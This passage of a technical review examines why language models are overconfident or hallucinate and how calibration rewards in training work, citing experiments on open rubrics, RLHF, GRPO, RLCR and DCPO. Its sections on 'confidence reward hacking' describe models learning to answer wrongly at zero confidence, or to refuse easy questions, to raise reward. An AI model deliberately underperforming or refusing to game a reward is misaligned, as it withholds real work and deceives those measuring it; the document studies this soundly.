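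If δ were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant and rescaling the total to 1 could lower the training loss. A model trained until no such easy improvement remains will therefore have a δ near zero.

### Calibration over text and calibration of answers

Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". Their measure of calibration, δ, compares the model's output with its training text, whereas ECE compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. Their conclusion therefore does not contradict the case for ECE-style calibration as a safety measure.

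The table shows three ways a model could respond when asked for birthdays it doesn't know. In each case, it knows half of the people's birthdays and gives those correctly with full confidence.

| Response about unfamiliar people | δ | False answers overall | Is its confidence calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, with 1/365 confidence | 0 | 49.9% | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0% | Yes, on the answers it gives |
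| Always "September 10", with 99% confidence | 0.5 | 49.9% | No |

The abstaining model makes no errors because it no longer writes like its training text, which always names a date. The earlier preprint, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that hallucinations are inevitable only for models that have had no further training. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, does arithmetic and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

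The second and third models have lost calibration over text to the same degree, so that loss is not in itself a cause for alarm. The danger is that right-or-wrong grading slightly favours the third model over the second, because some people were born on September 10 and a guess of that date is correct for them.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Tests could subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do, but a model that doesn't know the penalty can't adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. The rule can subtract L points for an error or award L/(1 + L) points for abstaining. Under both versions, answering is worthwhile above the same probability of being correct. The experiment used the second version.

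The experiment tested whether a scoring system would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and returns the first if they do. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

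Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
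| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) by 3 to 13 percentage points for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check even though it reduced errors. When the rule was stated, the check improved the score at all four penalties.

Part of this result comes from the design. With no penalty there is no reason to abstain, so a step that picks the better of the two answers replaced the check. The small gains in the "rule stated, penalty 0" column come from that step and are not evidence about abstention. With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the question did not mention the rule, so most of the incentive comes from penalising errors at all. Stating the rule also gives the model itself a chance to adapt, and the unassisted models did so to some extent. At a penalty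 of 1, GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models overestimated their chances or failed to apply the rule.

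### Objections to open rubrics

A model might abstain more often without following the stated threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions, which rose to 91% when Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which should make models abstain more, lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which a model consistently following the threshold would not do.

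Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. Moon showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 on this task, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 percentage points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. Training helped only partly. After Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3.

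These models were small, and the four frontier models in the Nature experiment did respond to the stakes. Moon's results mainly show that a model can abstain often without following the stated rule. They are weaker evidence against stating the rule. Detecting the failure requires stating a rule and testing it at several thresholds.

One way around the problem is to have ordinary software apply the threshold. Moon took the model's own judgement of each answer and recalibrated it on marked answers to estimate the chance that the answer was right. At a threshold of 0.5, this system answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, while the models given the "I abstain" line answered 7%. But when the marked answers came from a different set of questions, the system could do worse at a threshold of 0.75 than if it had always abstained.

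Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how much a mistake would matter, so a model that behaves well when the penalty for mistakes is stated may still guess when it isn't. Their categories of right, wrong and abstained also leave out useful hedged replies such as "I would guess". They answer that stating the penalty at least makes grading unambiguous, since developers would never agree on the right unstated penalty for every context.

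There is also a commercial objection to making models express uncertainty. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, whose essay is quoted in Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, argues that estimating uncertainty would raise costs and that users might leave if ChatGPT declined even 30% of their questions. OpenAI's article partly answers the objection about cost, because a model can identify its limits without much computation. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one with a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The objection about users is harder to dismiss. If people prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal, a company that competes for users has the same incentive to build overconfident models as one that competes on accuracy.

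### What human raters reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds that preference into training. Raters choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely.

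*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for the cause of overconfidence in how reward models and human raters judge expressions of certainty and doubt. A reward model gave average scores of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and −1.86 to answers with hedges such as "I think". Similarly, human raters in the preference data did not particularly favour emphatic answers, but they tended to reject hedged ones. Models trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the base models and those with only instruction-tuning used more hedges.

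Raters can make a model overconfident just by marking down answers that express doubt, including justified doubt, even if they don't favour expressions of certainty. A rater who doesn't know the answer can't tell a justified hedge from an unhelpful one.

The same bias appears more directly when responses state their confidence as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model tested scored the same response higher with a high confidence figure attached than with a low one, though by varying amounts. Models trained with RLHF also overstated their confidence on all five question sets in the study, which ranged from counting objects to professional knowledge.

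Moon compared successive versions of the four open models. Preference training, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but barely changed accuracy. Most of the change looked like a uniform sharpening of the probabilities, which temperature scaling can reverse. After Moon applied it, calibration error was within about 0.015 of its value before preference training. AUROC also barely changed, so at least on multiple-choice questions, preference training mostly raised confidence scores without changing their order.

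That is more encouraging than the plots for GPT-4, but it applies only where somebody can read the model's probabilities and has answers marked right or wrong with which to correct them. Chatbot users see only the model's words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces much of the miscalibration of instruction-tuned models to the way they assess answers they wrote themselves, which may partly explain the problem in chatbots.

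### Rewards for right answers

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. This removes human preferences from the reward but introduces the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that RLVR encourages guessing and can concentrate a model's probability on a single output.

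A short calculation shows how. Suppose the evidence available to a model leaves a 60% chance that answer A is right and a 40% chance that answer B is. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time. Anybody who then measures confidence by sampling the model repeatedly, or by reading its probability for A, will get 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. The reward pays for picking the likelier answer and nothing for preserving the odds.

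In practice, the effect depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of one Qwen model on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, produced an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning produced an ECE of 0.135 and an AUROC of 0.809. Reinforcement learning did reduce ECE slightly from its starting value, but only because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already too high. Ma and colleagues trained a different Qwen model with a right-or-wrong reward, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 as the model became more accurate.

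The reward does not always cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found overconfidence in models whose reward was a strictly proper scoring rule, which should have prevented it. The models stated probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes that involve chance, such as the results of biological experiments, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.

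They traced the fault to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training algorithm for reasoning models. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and computes each one's advantage as

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the average reward is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem because it shrinks large differences in reward and enlarges small ones.

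Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 0.8 and a group contains two reports, 0.8 and 0.9. The report of 0.9 earns 0.12 more reward than the other if the outcome is "yes" and 0.69 less if it is "no". The average difference is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 = −0.04, so the honest report is better. But with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the lower reward −1, whatever the size of the difference. A rare, large loss then counts no more than a frequent, small gain, so it no longer discourages exaggeration. The report of 0.9 has the higher reward 80% of the time, which makes its average advantage 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. By the same reasoning, a report of 0.99 would then be favoured over 0.9.

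Larger groups weaken this effect but do not remove it. In a simulation with 20 types of question whose true probabilities were known, GRPO pushed the reported probabilities to 0.01, the lowest value allowed, when the true probability was below one half, and to 0.99, the highest, when it was above. The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off one gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell.

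| Algorithm | Simulation: ECE | Simulation: AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | Gene experiments: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

RLOO and PPO are older algorithms that do not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all four, at 75% in the simulation and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen no problem. GRPO also gave nearly the same report whether the true probability was 0.6 or 0.9, so adjusting the report later could not recover the difference, as it could have if GRPO had only inflated confidence uniformly.

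Deleting one term from the algorithm fixes this problem. The same change would not fix ordinary RLVR, because the calculation with answers A and B applies to any algorithm that maximises the reward well. Bereket and Leskovec's result shows that a proper scoring rule in the reward protects calibration only if the training algorithm preserves the size of the rewards.

### Figures for recent frontier models

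Published figures for 2026 models still show that a model can be highly accurate yet rarely decline questions it can't answer correctly. For the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, the testing company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model answers wrongly instead of declining. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% in April 2026, but its hallucination rate was close to 90%. That means about 57 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 5 refusals per 100 questions. With one point per right answer, the model would score about 19 if each error lost one point and about −57 if each error lost three.

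*Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 later ranked first for accuracy on the same test and 15th for avoiding hallucination. The model also ranked first on the test's overall index, which combines the two measures. A scoring system that penalises errors can therefore still give the top score to a model that often guesses, if it answers enough questions correctly.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers, so it improved on accuracy alone, but it also gave more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, as Kalai and colleagues describe Anthropic's measure, only about half of the extra answers were right.

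OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases that users had flagged, so the figure is not comparable with rates on AA-Omniscience, where the questions are hard by design.

A hallucination rate also can't replace a calibration figure. It can fall because a model knows more or because it declines to answer more often, and it doesn't show how confident the model was in its remaining errors. The calibration errors on the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard are still the most useful public figures for measuring that confidence.

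## What happens when models are trained to report calibrated confidence?

If training for right answers makes models overconfident, one remedy is to add calibration to the training objective. This usually lowers calibration error, but a model can also close the gap between confidence and accuracy in unhelpful ways. Researchers have observed image classifiers assigning more similar confidence to right and wrong answers, and language models deliberately giving wrong answers.

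### Calibration losses for classifiers

The usual training loss, −ln p, keeps falling as the network's probability p for the correct class approaches 1. Label smoothing removes this incentive to push p towards 1 by changing the target. It takes a small amount ε from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the correct class's target becomes 1 − ε + ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so a probability of 0.99 for the correct class is too high.

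Focal loss keeps the target at 1 but gives less weight to examples the network already handles well:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

Focal loss with γ = 2 reduces an example's usual loss to a quarter when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, and to a hundredth at 0.9, so the network gains little from becoming more certain. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If one of two classes is correct 90% of the time, a network minimises its expected focal loss by reporting a probability of about 0.69 for that class. The method can still lower ECE, because this bias towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence that a large network would otherwise develop.

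A third approach adds a calibration error, computed on each training batch, to the loss. Roelofs and colleagues warned that much of this penalty may be sampling bias. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found that networks are typically calibrated on their own training data, which leaves the penalty little to correct. For example, a network that gets every training image right with a confidence near 1 has almost no calibration error on those images. The miscalibration appears on new data, where Carrell and colleagues found that calibration error rose by no more than the gap between test error and training error. More data, heavier augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and smaller models all narrow that gap, so they should improve calibration without a special loss.

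*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) found that many networks trained with calibration losses were worse at flagging their own mistakes. Label smoothing made the confidences of right and wrong predictions overlap more. Some methods lowered the overall ECE but raised it on correctly classified images, where the network had become underconfident. The paper's explanation is that these methods lower confidence on every example, including the easy ones.

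In an invented example of how this can happen, two networks each classify 100 images and get 90 right. The ECE uses one bin for each confidence value.

| | Ordinary loss | Loss that discourages high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on right answers | 0.99 on 80, 0.90 on 10 | 0.92 on 50, 0.85 on 40 |
| Confidence on wrong answers | 0.90 on 10 | 0.85 on 10 |
| ECE | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.78 |
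| Errors found by checking the 20 least confident | 10 | 4 on average |

The new loss improved ECE, but a reviewer with time to check only 20 images now misses more than half of the errors. Unlike temperature scaling, a training loss changes the network itself, so it can greatly change how the images rank by confidence.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, reports that many popular methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including some applied during training and some applied after it, were "more of a hindrance than a help" in predicting failures. Neither paper presents the conflict as unavoidable. The follow-up proposes steering training towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, on the theory that these minima are associated with a wider gap between the confidences of right and wrong predictions. The earlier paper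 found that calibration and failure prediction could improve together, though a developer who tracks only ECE cannot tell whether both have improved.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

A classifier trained on labelled images has to account for the correct label whatever it reports. A language model in reinforcement learning writes both the answer and the confidence, so the reward has to make it do well at both. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. If the model reports confidence q, it receives

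1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

A right answer with full confidence earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so the best report is q = p, and the expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties and show that they also hold for other bounded proper scoring rules, given a suitable weight. The logarithmic score does not guarantee both because its penalties are unbounded.

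The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the two relevant ones. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence as a number. The table compares it with a model trained only for correctness, both alone and paired with a second 7-billion-parameter model that learned to predict when the first was right. The held-out columns show averages over six question sets not used in training.

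| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Held-out accuracy | Held-out ECE | Held-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because the model's average confidence came to match its accuracy. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and reported 0.621 on every answer would score 0.235. RLCR's confidence scores also distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69. The average token probability of the correctness-only model's answers did so slightly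 better, with an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36.

The reward improved calibration much more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, and it used 113 tokens per question instead of 249. Across several attempts at a question, a vote weighted by confidence was also more accurate than a simple majority vote.

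On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The second model matched its ECE and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. RLCR also reached an AUROC of 0.78 when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 sample analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. But that version answered only 43.8% of questions correctly on held-out subjects, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 47.8% for the untrained model, possibly because the fine-tuning had overwritten earlier skills.

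### When a wrong answer pays better

A developer who cares more about calibration might double the weight of the Brier term. With weight k, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − k × p(1 − p).

For k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, the honest model's expected reward is −0.12. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and gets exactly 0, so deliberate failure is the best policy when p is below 0.5. With k = 1 the expected reward is p², which is never negative, so deliberate failure never has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

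Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with success probability p expects

V(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p).

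They call a reward non-hackable if honest reporting is always optimal and V rises with p. A weak version also allows ties. They prove that the weak version holds exactly when two conditions are met:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every confidence level, and neither side is positive.
2. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first condition expresses proper scoring in terms of derivatives. Under it, the reward for a right answer rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one falls, in the proportion that keeps c = p optimal. The slope of V then simplifies to f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so if it is non-negative there, it is non-negative everywhere. For the Brier reward with weight k, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. Rewarding correctness alone, with f = 1 and g =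 0, passes the weak test but gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

The slope also shows how training might gradually lead a model to fail. With weight 2 it is 4p − 1, which is negative below p = 0.25. A model with a 20% chance of being right can raise its expected reward from −0.12 to −0.08 by writing gibberish half the time and reporting 10% confidence. On such questions, every small reduction in effort raises the expected reward. Between 0.25 and 0.5, total failure still has the highest expected reward, but small steps towards it lower the reward.

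The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues penalise errors so that answering is worthwhile only above some confidence t. Tan and colleagues show that every weakly non-hackable reward is a weighted average of such rubrics over all values of t, plus fixed amounts that are either higher for right answers than for wrong ones or the same for both. The Brier reward with weight 1 gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), so rubrics with low thresholds count most.

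### Tests on small models

Tan and colleagues tried these rewards on three small models. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) on BigMath, the harder DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA and a modified HotpotQA. They trained Qwen 3 (4 billion) on DeepMath-103K and the modified HotpotQA, and a Gemma 4 model on the modified HotpotQA only. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bereket and Leskovec had identified as a cause of overconfidence.

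Modified HotpotQA leaves out two of the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with each question. Easy questions lose two irrelevant paragraphs, medium questions lose one relevant and one irrelevant paragraph, and hard questions lose both relevant ones, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
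|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 0.551 | 0.53 | 0.549 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.204 |
| Correctness and Brier, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.041 | 0.89 | 0.119 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.024 | 0.97 | 0.042 |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.005 | undefined | 0.000 |

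From the second row down, accuracy falls while ECE and the Brier score improve. AUROC, which detected the problem with the constant-confidence models discussed earlier, also improves as long as it is defined, because deliberate errors at zero confidence are very easy to tell from right answers. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside all three metrics. Accuracy minus the Brier score is a single figure that ranks the rewards sensibly, with 0.213 for weight 1, 0.168 for weight 2 and 0.054 for the logarithmic reward.

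Even accuracy can mislead if the developer compares a model only with its earlier version. Training with weight 2 raised overall accuracy slightly, from 27.9% before reinforcement learning to 28.6%. But while accuracy on easy questions rose from 44.2% to 53.0%, accuracy on hard ones fell from 12.2% to 9.6%. Tan and colleagues warn that selective hacking may therefore go unnoticed.

On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5's accuracy collapsed to 0.02% with weight 2, compared with 40.6% with weight 1 and 42.4% when only correctness was rewarded. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Yet the same reward did no visible damage on BigMath or the original HotpotQA, and Qwen 3 reached 69.1% on DeepMath with it, close to the 70.5% for weight 1. A model trained on a hackable reward therefore may or may not learn to exploit it.

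Tan and colleagues leave open what determines this. Starting accuracy may matter, since Qwen 2.5 began at about 16% on DeepMath, low enough that reducing effort immediately raises the reward, while Qwen 3 began at 33%. But Qwen 2.5 also began at only 25% on BigMath, and far lower on that dataset's hardest questions, without collapsing.

A logarithmic term is usable if its weight is small and the model cannot report confidences too close to zero. With a weight of about 0.19 and a minimum confidence of about 0.005, Qwen 2.5 kept its accuracy on all four datasets.

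### Is giving up always a fault?

The hard questions in modified HotpotQA lacked the relevant evidence, and many users would prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right. A judge model estimated how often Qwen 3 declined to answer these questions. The rate was 27% before training, 6% after training for correctness, 25% with weight 1 and 53% with weight 2. By this measure, the reward for correctness was worse for useful abstention than the hackable reward.

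Tan and colleagues describe how to build a reward that stops favouring effort below a chosen confidence level, for uses in which speculation is harmful. Weight 2 is a problem partly because nobody chose that level. It also reduces correct answers when the evidence is present, from 63% to 53% on easy questions. And it gives the same reward to an invented falsehood at zero confidence as to an open refusal, even though the falsehood would mislead a user who ignores the confidence figure.

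Developers can choose among non-hackable rewards to make a model's remaining errors lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues ordered several such rewards by how heavily they penalise overconfidence relative to underconfidence. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 percentage points when only correctness was rewarded, 18 with the reward that penalised overconfidence least, 2 with the Brier reward and less than 1 with a reward that penalises confident errors especially severely. The last reward would suit settings where a confident error does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

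### Confidence training after correctness training

Another approach is to train for correctness first and add calibration afterwards. Li and colleagues tried this with models that state their confidence before answering. In the second stage, the reward was

−(s − r)²,

where s is the stated confidence and r is the share of the model's sampled answers to the same question that were right. The confidence reward rose, but the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse questions or give trivial replies. Asked for the value of x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, it reported a confidence of 0.003 and said that it needed more context. The answer is −2.

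This reward doesn't depend on correctness, so the model can match s to r by changing either one. Estimating r for an unfamiliar problem is difficult, but refusing every time makes r zero, and a report near zero then matches it almost perfectly. The first stage of training didn't prevent this because the second stage didn't reward the skills taught in the first.

Li and colleagues' remedy, CoCA, trains for correctness and calibration at the same time. It applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence and the correctness reward only to the answer tokens. Refusing therefore earns the answer tokens no reward, even when it would increase the calibration reward.

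### Separate rewards

Ma and colleagues found that overconfidence grew while they trained Qwen3-8B for correctness. They also divide the credit, but for a different reason, arguing that a single reward puts accuracy and calibration in conflict. Their proof compares the two goals' gradients, the directions in which changing a model's weights improves each goal fastest. If the model is overconfident, and its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, the two gradients point in partly opposite directions. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely. Since these tend to have higher confidence, average confidence rises when calibration requires it to fall.

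The proof is narrower than its name, "gradient conflict", suggests. It treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although higher accuracy would also reduce overconfidence. It describes a single step of training, while Damani and colleagues' theorem concerns the end of training, where the best policy is both accurate and calibrated. Both results can therefore be true. And a model that states its confidence after answering can change its stated confidence without changing the answer.

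Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), uses this last possibility. The confidence tokens receive

−|confidence − target|,

where the target mixes the correctness of the particular answer (1 or 0) with the share of right answers in the group sampled for that question. The group share is a steadier signal than one right or wrong result.

This reward is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model is right on 70% of its attempts at a question but cannot distinguish the right attempts from the wrong ones, and the target gives both parts equal weight. The target is then 0.85 when the answer is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. Reporting the median target, 0.85, minimises the average absolute error but is overconfident. Ma and colleagues' guarantee of calibration assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the reward they used.

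The method nevertheless worked well in practice. The table gives averages over five mathematics tests, all using stated confidence.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The main reported reduction in ECE, from 0.435 to 0.128, is relative to the untrained model. RLCR achieved nearly all of it, so the main advantage of separate rewards in this comparison is the extra 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation alone from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

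### Does a joint reward cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues report that adding the Brier term hardly affects accuracy, while Ma and colleagues report that it clearly lowers accuracy. The table lists the comparisons between training for correctness only and training with the Brier reward at weight 1.

| Study | Model and test | Correctness only | With Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
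| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B, BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B, DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B, modified HotpotQA | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 32.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% |

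The loss is 2 points or less in six of the eight rows, and the two large losses are on competition mathematics and difficult programming. Part of the loss in mathematics comes from the format, because Ma and colleagues' model trained only for correctness dropped from 42.5% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 when it had to state its confidence. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so 7 points is about two problems.

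The shape of the reward gives a reason to expect the largest losses on hard questions. When only correctness is rewarded, raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward. With the Brier term, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of success, so the same improvement adds only 0.0075, while raising the chance from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925. The joint reward always rises with the chance of success, but it rises less for improvements on questions the model nearly always gets wrong than for improvements on those it nearly always gets right.

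One of Tan and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Their reward with the harshest penalty for confident errors is non-hackable, but when p is small it gives about half as much for progress as the Brier reward does. Qwen 2.5 scored 26.4% on DeepMath with this reward and 40.6% with the Brier reward, although its two scores on the easier BigMath were within a tenth of a point of each other.

Separating the rewards avoids this weakness in principle, because the answer tokens receive the full reward for correctness, but it did not always help in practice. When Li and colleagues compared the two designs in their own system, the joint reward gave higher accuracy in mathematics (52.8% against 49.9%). The evidence supports a small loss of accuracy from joint rewards on ordinary questions and possibly a larger one on very hard questions, but it does not show that the loss is unavoidable.

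### Results on held-out subjects

Calibration training only partly carries over to other subjects. After training on HotpotQA, RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the held-out question sets. That was still much better than the correctness-only model's 0.46, which was worse than the untrained model's 0.40. After training on mathematics, RLCR's held-out ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for correctness only. Damani and colleagues also added up the HotpotQA-trained model's confidences in its different answers to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar questions.

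Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on mathematics, then tested it on mathematics, programming and factual questions. Their comparison shows how much the choice of test can affect the results.

| | Joint reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: ECE | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Mathematics: AUROC | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Programming: ECE | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Programming: AUROC | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions: ECE | 0.24 | 0.22 |
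| Factual questions: AUROC | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The model's ECE on programming was 0.22 before any of this training, so the joint reward had not improved it. An AUROC of 0.52 is hardly better than chance. A developer who tested only on mathematics would have chosen the joint reward, which was ahead there on accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

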